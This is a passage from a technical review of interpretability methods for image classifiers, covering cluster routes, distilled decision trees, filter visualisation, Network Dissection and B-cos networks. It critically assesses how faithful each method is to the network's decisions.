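*PathFinder* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2022) traces a simpler kind of route that needs no probabilities. It groups each layer's activity with k-means, which finds a chosen number of centres and assigns every image to the nearest one. It then draws bands between pairs of clusters, with widths that show how many images move between them. In a network trained on handwritten digits, with 30 clusters in one layer and 15 in the next, four routes covered 97.3% of the zeros. The average images of the four clusters were zeros in four handwriting styles. Very thin bands showed unusual cases, such as a few zeros that passed through a cluster of sixes.

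Neat routes like these show that the network's layers separate the digits, but not that the network processes the four styles differently, since k-means will split any large group when there are more clusters than distinct groups. İrsoy and Alpaydın judged the routes by looking at them.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, took over this idea and added measurements. Their procedure is:

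1. Run training images through the network and record the activations at a few chosen layers.
2. Group each layer's activations with k-means and store the centres.
3. For a new image, find the nearest centre in each layer and write down the sequence, such as 2→5→1.

This method treats each layer separately, unlike the Viterbi route, so a rare jump between states stays visible. Each state covers the whole layer, as in Konforti and colleagues' fully connected network. Kroeger and Bindschaedler skip the early convolutional layers because, they argue, these mainly extract features. Their routes through convolutional networks run from the last convolutional layer through the fully connected layers to the logits, leaving out most of the processing that turns pixels into patterns.

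### A planted colour cue

Kroeger and Bindschaedler first tried the method where they knew the right answer. They took the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 and pasted a red patch on 90% of the cats and a blue one on 90% of the dogs. The network they trained on these images reached 96.5% on similar test images but only 54% when the patch colours were random, so it was plainly relying on the patches. (Planting a cue like this is a general way of testing explanations, which a later section covers.)

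They clustered four layers, the last of which was the logits. Three routes accounted for almost all of 10,000 images:

| Route | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | all blue but 2 |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | all red but a handful |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed |

The routes follow the patch even more closely than they follow the animal, which is the right result. Anyone who looked through the pictures on the first two routes would have noticed the patches.

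The steps of the routes are less impressive. Images with mixed colours share their first three states with the red-patched cats, and only the logits separate them. An animal with a green patch therefore takes the same route through the hidden layers as a cat with a red one. With two clusters per layer, k-means apparently separated only "blue" from "not blue".

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also report purity, the share of images on a route that belong to its most common class. It fell from 0.96 on the normal test images to 0.54 when the colours were random. These values nearly match the network's accuracy on the two sets. Since the last state of the route comes from the logits, purity measures little here beyond accuracy.

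### What 90% faithfulness means

Kroeger and Bindschaedler define faithfulness as how well a route predicts the network's label. They encode each route as a row of zeros and ones, with a single 1 per layer marking the route's cluster in that layer. They then train a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the network's label from these rows. The faithfulness score is the share of images for which the forest's prediction matches the network's.

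They measured this on photographs from the CelebA collection of celebrity faces. The network classified each person as bald or as having black, blond, brown or grey hair, and each hidden layer had five clusters.

| States in the route | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Logits only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| Hidden layers only | 78% |
| Hidden layers and logits, 5 clusters | 81% |
| Hidden layers and logits, 10 clusters | 88% |
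| Hidden layers and logits, 15 clusters | about 90% |

The 90% figure includes the logits, which determine the label. All of the gain from 81% to 90% comes from recording the logits in finer detail. With enough clusters, the logits alone would bring the score close to 100% without explaining anything. A fairer figure for the route through the network is 78%.

Even 78% is hard to interpret. The routes came from the training images, 90.1% of which the network classified correctly. An unrelated classifier with the same accuracy on these images would agree with the network on at least 80% of them, because each would be wrong on only about 10%. Its labels would therefore predict the network's output better than the hidden-layer route does, despite playing no part in the decision. Agreement of this kind shows that the route and the label carry similar information. In the terms used earlier, it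 is at most behavioural faithfulness, and even then only the forest's behaviour matches the network's.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler acknowledge that their routes offer "statistical correlation as opposed to causal" guarantees, and that they complement circuit analysis rather than replace it. But they make stronger claims about individual routes. The images on one route to "grey hair" showed men in formal suits with dark grey hair, and a misclassified man on that route fitted the same description. They conclude that clothing and hair shade very likely guided the decision. They tested the colour patches by randomising the cue, and accuracy collapsed. They did not run a similar test on the suits, and older male celebrities may tend to wear suits in photographs.

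Of the 625 routes possible with five clusters in each of four layers, only 131 occurred, and 40 of these covered about 93% of the images. A person could look through all of them, which is an advantage over inspecting thousands of filters.

Routes also change more readily than predicted labels. After small random shifts and changes of scale, images kept 78% of their states on average, while accuracy stayed at 92%. Kroeger and Bindschaedler interpret this as an early warning that the network's internal processing has become unstable. Some images may instead lie near the border between two clusters, where a tiny change in activity can flip the state. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring how far the activations moved.

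### A vision transformer, and images unlike the training data

For a larger test, Kroeger and Bindschaedler took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and clustered the activity in three of its blocks and its logits, using 20 clusters for each block and 100 for the logits. This allows 800,000 possible routes. Across 150,000 images, 28,712 of these routes occurred (3.6%), and the 1,000 most common covered 47% of the images.

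Kroeger and Bindschaedler take this as a sign that a modest set of routes dominates. But 150,000 images could fill at most 19% of the routes, and the average route had about five images. More than half of the images fall outside the top 1,000 routes, and 1,000 is already far more than a person would want to inspect.

To name the states, they compared routes that differ in a single layer and asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to describe the visual difference. Its labels for the first block included "cool blue hues" and "warm red-orange tones", and those for a later block included clear skies and cloudy backgrounds. Some labels, such as "forms", "shapes" and "light", were too vague to be useful. The labels describe what the pictures in a group have in common, which may not be the reason they were grouped together.

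Rare routes turned out to be useful for spotting images unlike the training data, on which networks are often wrong but confident. The detector flags an image if few training images share its route. It also marks any layer where the activity fits its cluster unusually badly. Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested it on networks for faces, house numbers and CIFAR-10, using seven kinds of foreign image for each. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is guessing), averaged over the seven kinds:

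| Network trained on | Network's own confidence | ODIN, a refinement of it | Rare routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| House numbers | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The advantage on CIFAR-10 is large, but part of it may come from tuning the number of clusters on a collection of random images that also supplied one of the seven test sets.

However, the detector's success is not evidence for the explanations, because it builds its routes differently. It reduces each layer to six statistics, such as the maximum, mean and variance, and clusters those with a Gaussian mixture. These statistics don't depend on which neurons have which activations, so two images that activate entirely different neurons to the same degree would get the same state. The routes can therefore show that a layer's activity is unusual, but not which patterns the network detected.

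## Replacing the network with a tree and reading its likeliest branch

The cluster routes in the previous section describe the network itself. Researchers can also train a simpler model to imitate the network, and explain that model instead. A decision tree is a natural choice because it reaches each answer through a short series of decisions that a person can follow.

Frosst and Hinton (2017) took this approach in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* because they thought it wise to stop trying to understand a network through its individual hidden units. Their tree is "soft", meaning that an image goes both ways at each fork, with a probability for each side. The method is still in use, and Shamir (2025) provides a recent implementation in *Soft Decision Tree classifier*.

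### A filter at every fork

Each inner node $i$ has a learned filter $w_i$ and a bias $b_i$. The filter has one weight for every pixel, so it covers the whole image at once instead of sliding over it like a convolutional filter. The node turns the weighted sum of the pixels, plus the bias, into the probability of going right:

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

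The image is more likely to go right the better it matches the filter. A larger constant $\beta$ moves the probabilities closer to 0 or 1. For a sum of 2.2, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 raises the probability of going right from 0.9 to 0.988.

Each leaf $\ell$ holds a list of class probabilities $Q^\ell$, which the tree learns in training and then uses for every image. The probability of reaching a leaf, $P^\ell(x)$, is the product of the probabilities along its branch. If $T_k$ is the target probability for class $k$, training minimises

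$$\sum_\ell P^\ell(x)\Big(-\sum_k T_k \log Q^\ell_k\Big)$$

The part in brackets is the cross-entropy between the target and the leaf. The loss is lowest when all the probability goes to the leaf that fits the target best, so training pushes each node to send a given input mostly to one side. Frosst and Hinton also penalise nodes that send nearly all inputs to the same side, because such nodes tended to get stuck. The targets combine the true labels with the network's probabilities, so an image of a 3 that the network gives a small probability of being an 8 provides the tree with information about both digits.

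### One branch or all of them

To explain a label, Frosst and Hinton take the leaf with the highest probability and list the filters along its branch, with the direction taken at each. In a small tree trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one of the lowest nodes separates 3 from 8. Its filter looks for ink in the two places where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. (The next section covers what a filter's match with an image shows.)

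Their main tree has eight levels of decisions and 256 leaves. Suppose the best branch has a probability of 0.9 at each of its eight nodes. The probability of the whole branch is then

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

and the other 255 leaves share the remaining 0.57. If the tree averages over its leaves, more than half of the prediction comes from branches that the explanation leaves out. They can even change the label. If the best leaf puts all its probability on 3 and the others put all theirs on 8, the average gives 8 a probability of 0.57. Explaining an averaged answer would take the filters at all 255 inner nodes.

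The branch therefore explains the prediction only if the prediction comes from that leaf alone. Frosst and Hinton's tree predicts this way, and they found that averaging over all the leaves was only marginally more accurate. A branch with probability 0.43 then fully explains the label, although a small change to the image might make another leaf the most likely. Sharper forks reduce this risk. In the example, doubling $\beta$ would raise the branch's probability from 0.43 to 0.91.

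Taking the more likely side at every fork can miss the most likely branch. Suppose an image goes left at the root with probability 0.6 and the next fork splits evenly, so each leaf on that side has probability 0.30. If the image instead goes right, with probability 0.4, the next fork leads to one leaf with probability 0.9. That leaf has an overall probability of 0.36, the highest in the tree.

### What the MNIST accuracies imply about agreement

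Frosst and Hinton report each model's accuracy, but not how often the tree gave the same label as the network. Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, the network got 79 wrong and the distilled tree 324. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 245 images, if the tree repeated all 79 of the network's mistakes, and at most 403, if they never erred on the same image.

| Model | Accuracy | Possible agreement with the network |
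|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.21% | |
| Tree trained on labels only | 94.45% | 93.66% to 95.24% |
| Tree trained on labels and the network's outputs | 96.76% | 95.97% to 97.55% |

The tree trained without the network's outputs agrees with the network on at least 93.66% of the images, because both are usually right. Distillation raises agreement by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points, so most of the agreement would exist without it, as with the cluster routes.

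The gap is wider on harder data. For a dataset of capital letters described by simple numerical features, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%. The group of networks it imitated reached 95.9%, so the tree's predictions must differ from theirs in at least 14.9% of cases.

### Trees inside the classifier

Trees that work directly on pixels do poorly on photographs, so later researchers placed the tree after the convolutional layers. In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) train the tree and the layers together. Each node holds a prototype, a pattern of activations taken from a patch of a training photograph. The node finds the position in the new image whose activations are closest to the prototype, and the image goes right with probability $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between them. One branch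 identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye.

With about 202 prototypes, the tree classified photographs of 200 bird species with 82.2% accuracy, using an average of 8.3 decisions per image. The likeliest leaf gave the same label as averaging over all leaves for 99.9% of images, and taking the likelier side at each fork gave that label for 98.7%. A single branch of this tree is therefore a good account even of the averaged answer.

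These figures compare two ways of running the same tree. They don't measure agreement with a separate network, because there isn't one here; the tree is the classifier's last stage. But the convolutional layers still compute the distances, and Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always clear why the model treats an image as similar to a prototype. The branches can also show when a label is based on poor evidence. One tree used a green leaf to tell a gray catbird from a black tern, which the training photographs usually show against sky or water.

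Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, build a neural-backed decision tree by replacing only the final layer of an existing network with a tree. Each class is a leaf and keeps its row of weights from the replaced layer. The method pairs classes with similar weights, then joins the pairs into larger groups, up to the root. Each inner node's weights are the average of the weights of the classes below it, so its score is the average of those classes' logits. At each fork, a softmax turns the children's scores into probabilities.

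This rearrangement can change the label even though every logit stays the same. Suppose the logits are 5 for cat, −1 for dog, 3.2 for car and 2.8 for truck. The network picks cat with a probability of 78%. The tree first compares the average logits of animals and vehicles. Dog's low logit pulls the animal average down to 2, below the vehicle average of 3, so the tree gives vehicles 73%. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives car 44% and cat 27%, so the tree picks car.

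Such reversals seem common when there are many classes. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-18, a mid-sized convolutional network. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Images | Original network | Tree, no retraining | Tree, retrained | Retrained, likelier side at each fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.97% | 94.38% | 94.82% | 94.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 61.93% | 77.09% | 74.29% |
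| TinyImageNet | 64.13% | 45.51% | 63.77% | 61.60% |

Without retraining, the CIFAR-100 tree must contradict the original network on at least 14% of images. Wan and colleagues address this by retraining the network with an extra loss that rewards correct answers from the tree. The resulting tree is accurate, but its branches explain the last step of the retrained network and may not explain the original network's decisions.

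The node names need checking too. Wan and colleagues take names such as "animal" from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, and test them on classes the network was not trained on. A node named "animal or vehicle" sorted 74.8% of images from 71 new classes correctly. But a CIFAR-10 tree sent 88% of seashore photographs to a group of vehicles with blue surroundings, so that branch evidently responds to water or colour as well as to vehicles.

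### Trees that summarise a network's reasons

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, use a tree to group images by the reasons for their scores. They first retrain the network so that each filter in the top convolutional layer responds to one part of an animal, such as the head. The retrained network only classifies whether an image shows a given category, such as a bird. For each image, they approximate the score as a weighted sum of the filters' activations, with weights from the gradient.

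Every image of the category starts as its own leaf. The procedure repeatedly merges groups with similar weights, and each merged group keeps only the filters that matter to it. Nodes describe common reasons near the root and rarer ones near the leaves. Placing a new image in the tree requires the gradient weights that the network produces for that image, so the tree can't be used without the network.

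A tree can give mostly the same labels as the network while describing the filters' contributions badly. For VGG-16 on bird photographs, the tree classified 91.5% of images correctly using the coarsest level of explanation, which had five groups. The network classified 96.5% correctly, so the two gave the same label to at least 88% of images. Zhang and colleagues also compared each filter's estimated contribution with the product of its activation and gradient. The average match was 0.21, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With about 430 groups, the match rose to 0.37, but the tree's accuracy fell to 88.9%.

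The explanation is more accurate for whole body parts. Zhang and colleagues removed the activations of all the filters for a part and measured the drop in the score. The five-group explanation differed from the measured drop by an average of 1.3% of the network's average score. They call their tree an approximate explanation, partly because each group ignores minor filters.

Song, Zhang and colleagues object in *Tree-like Decision Distillation* that a tree built on the final layer leaves most of the network unexplained, so they look for a tree of decisions spread over the layers. At the 37th layer of a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, matching images to their nearest neighbours identified the exact class only 51% of the time, but separated vehicles from animals with 87% to 91% accuracy. They estimate that 51% accuracy on exact classes would by itself give about 77% accuracy on vehicles versus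 animals, so broad distinctions seem to emerge before fine ones.

Song and colleagues then train a smaller network to make the same broad distinctions in its middle layers. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-20 trained this way reached 71.53% accuracy, compared with 70.66% for ordinary distillation and 72.34% for the larger network. Accuracy can't establish their claim that the smaller network gains the same problem-solving process as the larger one, and they report no measure of agreement between the two. The targets for the middle layers also depend only on an image's class, so they contain no information about how the larger network processed a particular image.

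### Showing that the tree decides as the network does

When a soft tree answers from a single leaf, its likeliest branch is exactly how it decides. Frosst and Hinton do not claim that the network decides the same way. They write that the tree "works in a completely different way", and they recommend using it in place of the network. The branch then explains the decisions that people actually receive, but accuracy on MNIST is 2.45 points lower. Anyone who keeps the network and presents the branch as its reasoning needs further evidence.

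Accurate models agree on most images, so a useful first step is to compare the tree's agreement with the network against a control. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) train a second student (a model that imitates a teacher) in the same way but from a different teacher, and check how often it agrees with the first teacher. In their experiments, such students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own student did.

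The same control would work for a tree. If a tree distilled from another network agrees with the original network equally well, the agreement comes from the task and not from anything particular to that original network. The images the network gets wrong are especially informative, because a tree can match the network's correct answers just by classifying correctly. For MNIST, this means checking whether the tree repeats the network's 79 mistakes.

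High agreement is hard to reach even when the copy is another network instead of a tree. Stanton and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks to copy networks of the same design on CIFAR-100, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on only 77% of test images. Agreement came close to 100% only when a copy's starting weights were near the original's final weights. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement always fell short of 100%.

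A tree's average agreement with the network can also hide branches that match it poorly. *ReasonX* (2026) therefore labels each leaf of a substitute tree with the estimated probability that the original model gives the same prediction there, so readers can see whether a particular branch is reliable.

None of these checks examines the network's internal activations. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes an algorithm that uses them to extract a tree from a network. The algorithm assumes that the activations linearly encode every path from the tree's root, meaning that a weighted sum of activations can show whether an image has met the conditions along that path. One could test this at each fork by trying to predict the tree's decision from the activations. Success would show that the information is present, though the network may not use it. A stronger test is to change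 those activations and check whether the network's label changes as the tree predicts.

An exact conversion makes such tests unnecessary. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) turn each ReLU neuron into a fork, with one side for "on" and the other for "off". Once every neuron's state is fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the pixels, so each branch reproduces the network's arithmetic. The full tree would be far too large to build, so their program adds only the branches that training images follow.

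Even one such branch is unreadable for a large image classifier. The first layer of VGG-16 alone would add about 3.2 million forks, each testing a weighted combination of pixels. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a similar problem with soft trees, whose forks are hard to interpret because each combines many inputs. Monke and colleagues reduce their tree to scores for how much each input matters, but acknowledge that image tasks may still be too large for the method.

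## Working out what a filter responds to

The paths and routes in the earlier sections pass through filters or clusters identified only by number, so a reader still has to find out what each one responds to in an image. Researchers can read this from the weights of a filter that acts directly on the pixels, but for deeper filters they have to infer it from how the filter behaves on many images. Each way of inferring it can mislead.

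### Why only first-layer filters can be read directly

The weighted sum that a filter computes at each position is the dot product of its weights $w$ and the patch of input $x$ underneath. It also equals a product of two lengths and a cosine:

$$w \cdot x = \|w\|\,\|x\|\cos(w,x)$$

The cosine measures how well the two patterns match, from −1 to 1. The length $\|x\|$ depends only on how large the input values are. A high activation can therefore come from a good match or from a bright patch. The edge filter from the first section, whose rows are all (−1, 0, 1), shows the difference:

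| Patch | Dot product | Length of patch | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint edge: every row is (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 1.73 | 0.71 |
| One bright pixel: 4 in the top right corner, 0 elsewhere | 4 | 4 | 0.41 |

The bright pixel gets the higher activation although the edge is the better match.

Among patches of equal length, however, the one with the same pattern as the filter's weights produces the highest activation. Drawing a first-layer filter's weights as an image therefore shows what the filter matches best. Shahroudnejad (2021), in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*, gives the example of AlexNet, whose first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. Drawn as small colour images, they show edges at various angles and pairs of opposing colours, such as blue and orange. The filters in Frosst and Hinton's soft tree are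 readable for the same reason.

In the second layer, the weights multiply other filters' outputs instead of pixels. A large weight on filter 7's output shows that its pattern matters, but not what the pattern is.

*Understanding learned CNN features through Filter Decoding with Substitution* (Rafegas and Vanrell, 2015) tries to translate deeper filters back into pixels. Earlier researchers had run the layers backwards with transposed filters, which only roughly invert the original operation. Rafegas and Vanrell instead replace each weight in the deeper filter with a picture of the filter it multiplies, scaled by that weight, and add the pictures where they overlap. They enlarge the result at each pooling layer and continue down to the pixels.

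In one dimension, let a first-layer filter (−1, 1) detect a rise in brightness, and let a second-layer filter (1, −1) subtract its output at the next position from its output at this one. Substitution gives

$$(-1, 1, 0) - (0, -1, 1) = (-1, 2, -1)$$

which is a template for a thin bright line. If the network has no thresholds, this template reproduces the second filter exactly. A ReLU between the layers spoils it:

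| Input | First-layer outputs after ReLU | Second filter | Decoded template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line: (0, 1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Edge: (0, 1, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The template depicts a line detector, but the real filter gives the same output for a line and an edge.

Rafegas and Vanrell tested the method on LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits with only one ReLU. The decoded filters looked like edges, then bars and corners, and finally whole digits. The mean squared error between the templates' responses and the network's was 0.002 at the third layer, 0.012 at the fifth, and 0.078 at the seventh, which comes after the ReLU. Rafegas and Vanrell left photographs and the effects of ReLU to future work. In networks such as VGG-16, a ReLU follows every convolution, so a single fixed template cannot describe a deep filter.

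### The patches that excite a filter most

The most common alternative is to run a collection of images through the network, find the positions where the filter is most active, and crop the part of the image that feeds into each position. The researcher's choices of collection and number of patches to show both affect what the filter appears to respond to. For example, a filter for snow will appear to respond to something else in a collection of indoor scenes.

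The few patches that activate a filter most also show only its strongest responses. A late layer of VGG-16 has 14 by 14 positions, so 50,000 images produce 9.8 million activations per filter, and the top ten are about one in a million. If a filter responds strongly to bicycle wheels and moderately to anything round, all ten patches may show wheels, yet its moderate response to a clock face could still influence the label "clock". Sampling patches from several levels of activation would reveal these moderate responses.

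Cropping assumes that whatever caused the activation is inside the patch. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that for vision transformers, cropped patches work only when a feature responds to something in one part of the image.

### Images optimised to excite a filter

Researchers can also generate an image for a filter. They start from noise, hold the network's weights fixed, and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the filter's activation $a$. The aim is to find

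$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

where $R$ penalises images that look unnatural. It may penalise very large pixel values or fine-grained noise, and some researchers use a separate network trained to generate realistic images. A stronger constraint gives a more recognisable picture, but more of what makes it recognisable then comes from the constraint and less from the filter. For a filter with several uses, Shahroudnejad describes a variant that clusters its top photographs and starts one optimisation from the average of each cluster.

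An optimised image has an advantage over photographs because it leaves out accidental details that do not affect the filter. But it is useful only if the filter processes it much as it processes photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) shows that this condition can fail badly.

They first altered networks deliberately. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. A small added classifier outputs $z = 1$ for a photograph and $z = 0$ for an image produced by the optimiser. With a constant $k$ at least as large as any activation of $D$ or $F$, a new unit computes

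$$A = \text{relu}(D - kz) + \text{relu}(F + kz - k)$$

For a photograph, the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During optimisation, the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$, so the optimiser produces a doughnut for a unit that responds only to feathers in photographs. Classifying the inputs is easy because the optimiser starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time.

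Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1. They could make the optimiser produce another class's picture for each unit or, with a small change, the *Mona Lisa*. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Geirhos and colleagues' other method needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that optimised images usually activate a filter much more strongly than any photograph does. They added filters with biases so negative that they stay inactive on photographs and respond only at these extreme activations, where they determine what the optimised image looks like. The optimised images for all 512 filters in one layer of a ResNet-50 were then nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

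Both methods tamper with the network by adding parts that an inspection of its architecture would reveal. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) avoids this by retraining the existing weights, with a loss term that keeps the internal activations close to the original. A common safeguard is to compare optimised images with the photographs that activate a filter most strongly, but the attack in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) changes both. So neither kind of picture is reliable evidence about a network supplied by someone with a reason to mislead.

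Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered Inception-V1, which matters more for ordinary use. They took last-layer units, whose classes are known, and compared the activations that a class's optimised image and its photographs produced in every earlier layer. They scaled the rank correlation so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. The optimised images scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, where an optimised "cat" resembled a photograph of a cat about as little as a photograph of a pizza does. The similarity rose only in the last third.

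One possible reason is that any unfamiliar image would score badly. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with photographs from two other datasets, including one with no objects from ImageNet's classes. In most layers, same-class photographs in those datasets resembled each other much more than the optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs. The optimised images may still be more unusual than either dataset. Either way, an optimised image of a late unit is poor evidence of how the network processed a photograph up to that unit. This also weakens the evidence from the fig and bird images that Khakzar and colleagues generated from their paths.

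More generally, you can infer little about the rest of a function from where it peaks. Suppose a filter's activation depends only on a patch's brightness, from 0 to 1. One filter stays at 0 until brightness 0.5, then rises to 1 at full brightness. Another rises from 0 to 1 by brightness 0.5 and stays there. Both filters have their minimum on a black patch and their maximum on a white one, but on a mid-grey patch the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

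Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even someone who knows which inputs minimise and maximise a neural network unit's output, and the output for each, cannot be sure of predicting its other outputs better than by always guessing the midpoint of those two values. This is a worst-case result, and real filters may be more regular. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

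### Comparing activations with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replace a person's impression of the pictures with a score. They assembled a dataset called Broden, in which people and software had labelled objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each filter, the procedure is:

1. Record the filter's activation at every position in every image.
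2. Set a threshold that the activation exceeds at 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labels and mark the area above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled by the area that is either, over the whole dataset. This is the intersection over union (IoU).
5. Name the filter after the concept with the highest IoU, provided it exceeds 0.04.

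The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient for small concepts. If a concept covers 1% of the area and the filter marks 0.5%, only about 12% of the marked area has to fall on the concept, compared with the 1% expected by chance. If the concept covers 20% of the area, the same filter scores at most 0.5/20 = 0.025, even when everything it marks is on the concept, so it gets no name. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of named filters but not how different networks ranked.

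Network Dissection asked people to judge the names it gave to filters in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. In the last convolutional layer, raters agreed with earlier human descriptions for 194 of 256 filters. For those 194, they accepted 71% of the automatic names, and a new group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, raters accepted 82% of the human descriptions but only 37% of the automatic names, partly because the method's dataset, Broden, has too few colours and textures to describe those filters. The method can only find concepts that are in Broden, and it keeps only the best name even if a filter passes the cut-off for several.

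Bau and colleagues also tested whether single filters are the right units to name. They replaced the last layer's 256 filters with random mixtures of them, using a rotation that the next layer could reverse exactly. The rotated network would therefore classify every image as before, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching filter fell by 80%. Single filters evidently match human concepts much more often than arbitrary mixtures do.

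The rotation also shows that a network can use the same information whether or not its filters have readable meanings. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the match between labelled regions and activations is only about 30%, and that a match does not show what removing the filter would do.

### Naming filters after classes

Labelling pixels takes a lot of work. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters* (Nguyen and Weller, 2021) proposes Filtag, which needs only the class of each image. Filtag scales the activations in each layer to between 0 and 1 and averages each filter's map, first over positions and then over all images of a class. It then assigns the class as a tag to the filters with the highest averages in each layer, either the top $k$ or the top share $q$.

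With $k = 1$, one filter in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 had the tags goldfinch, toucan and European fire salamander, which suggests that it responds to a yellow and black pattern. Another had table lamp, yurt and lampshade, which suggests that it responds to a trapezoid. Nguyen and Weller reviewed 100 filters by hand and found that 88 of them had tags with something in common. They did not review shuffled tags for comparison, and people can probably find something in common among many small groups of classes.

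The tags become harder to read as each class tags more filters. With $k = 1$, a thousand classes give the layer's 512 filters about two tags each. With $q = 25\%$, each class tags 128 filters, so the average filter has 250 tags. Nguyen and Weller got their best test result with this second setting. The image's class was among the 50 most frequent tags of the filters active for that image about 80% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing, so the activations clearly carry information about the class. But 250 tags do not give a filter a meaning, and Nguyen and Weller acknowledge the trade-off.

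Ranking by average activation also favours filters that are highly active for everything. Such a filter may get tags from many classes, while one that responds weakly to only one class gets none. Morcos and colleagues used a selectivity score that corrects for this by subtracting the filter's average activation on the other classes.

Nguyen and Weller use the tags to explain errors, such as VGG-16 classifying a photograph labelled "mortarboard" as "academic gown" with 83.8% confidence. Filters with both tags were active, and they conclude that the network extracted features of both classes. This is plausible because the photograph shows both objects, but gowns and mortarboards often appear together in training photographs too, so a filter tagged "academic gown" may respond to the hat.

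### Activations that vary with the output

All the methods so far describe a filter without measuring whether it affected the label. Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, bring in the output. They make 50 copies of an image, multiplying each pixel by a random number close to 1, and run them all through the network. If $a_i$ is a neuron's activation on copy $i$ and $o_i$ the network's output, they rank neurons by the size of the correlation

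$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(o_i - \bar o)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2\,\sum_i (o_i - \bar o)^2}}$$

They also rank neurons by "precision", which is high when an active neuron's output barely changes from copy to copy. For the top five neurons in each layer, they then trace the activation back to a patch of the image.

Unlike a fixed tag, the correlation has the advantage of depending on the image and label, but it does not measure influence. Two filters that cover the same pixels rise and fall together, so if only one affects the output, both can correlate with it. With only fifty copies, the largest correlation among 4,000 filters unrelated to the output would be about 0.5 by chance. The noise also multiplies the pixel values, so a black pixel with value zero never changes, and a filter for black plumage may hardly vary.

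Lengerich and colleagues tested the rankings on a VGG-16 trained to detect people, using five images:

| Ranking of neurons | Top 5: patches showing a person | Top 5: accuracy of a classifier trained on the patches | Top 20: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output | 93% | 70.5% | 93.1% |
| Precision | 96% | 94.0% | 90.1% |
| Sum of weights | 94% | 60.7% | 70.3% |
| Variance of weights | 91% | 78.7% | 94.8% |

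Ranking by weights selects the same neurons for every image, yet 94% of the patches chosen by the sum of weights showed a person. The location test therefore hardly distinguishes the methods. The accuracies don't clearly favor any method either, and they measure only whether the patches help a new classifier. Testing whether the original network relied on the neurons would require switching them off, which Lengerich and colleagues did not do.

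### Training a network so that strong responses mean good matches

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the solution may be to constrain the network instead of trying to explain an arbitrary one. B-cos networks do this by changing the filter's formula. If $\hat w$ is the weights scaled to length 1, the filter computes

$$\hat w \cdot x \; |\cos(w,x)|^{B-1}$$

With $B = 1$, this is an ordinary dot product with scaled weights. A larger $B$ reduces the output for poor matches. In the edge filter example, setting $B = 2$ gives an output of 0.87 for the faint edge and 0.67 for the bright pixel, so the better match now produces the larger output.

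The output can never exceed the length of the patch, and equals it only when the match is perfect. A large logit therefore requires good matches throughout the network. *B-cos Networks* (2022) explains that training for large logits on the correct class pushes the weights to align with patterns specific to that class.

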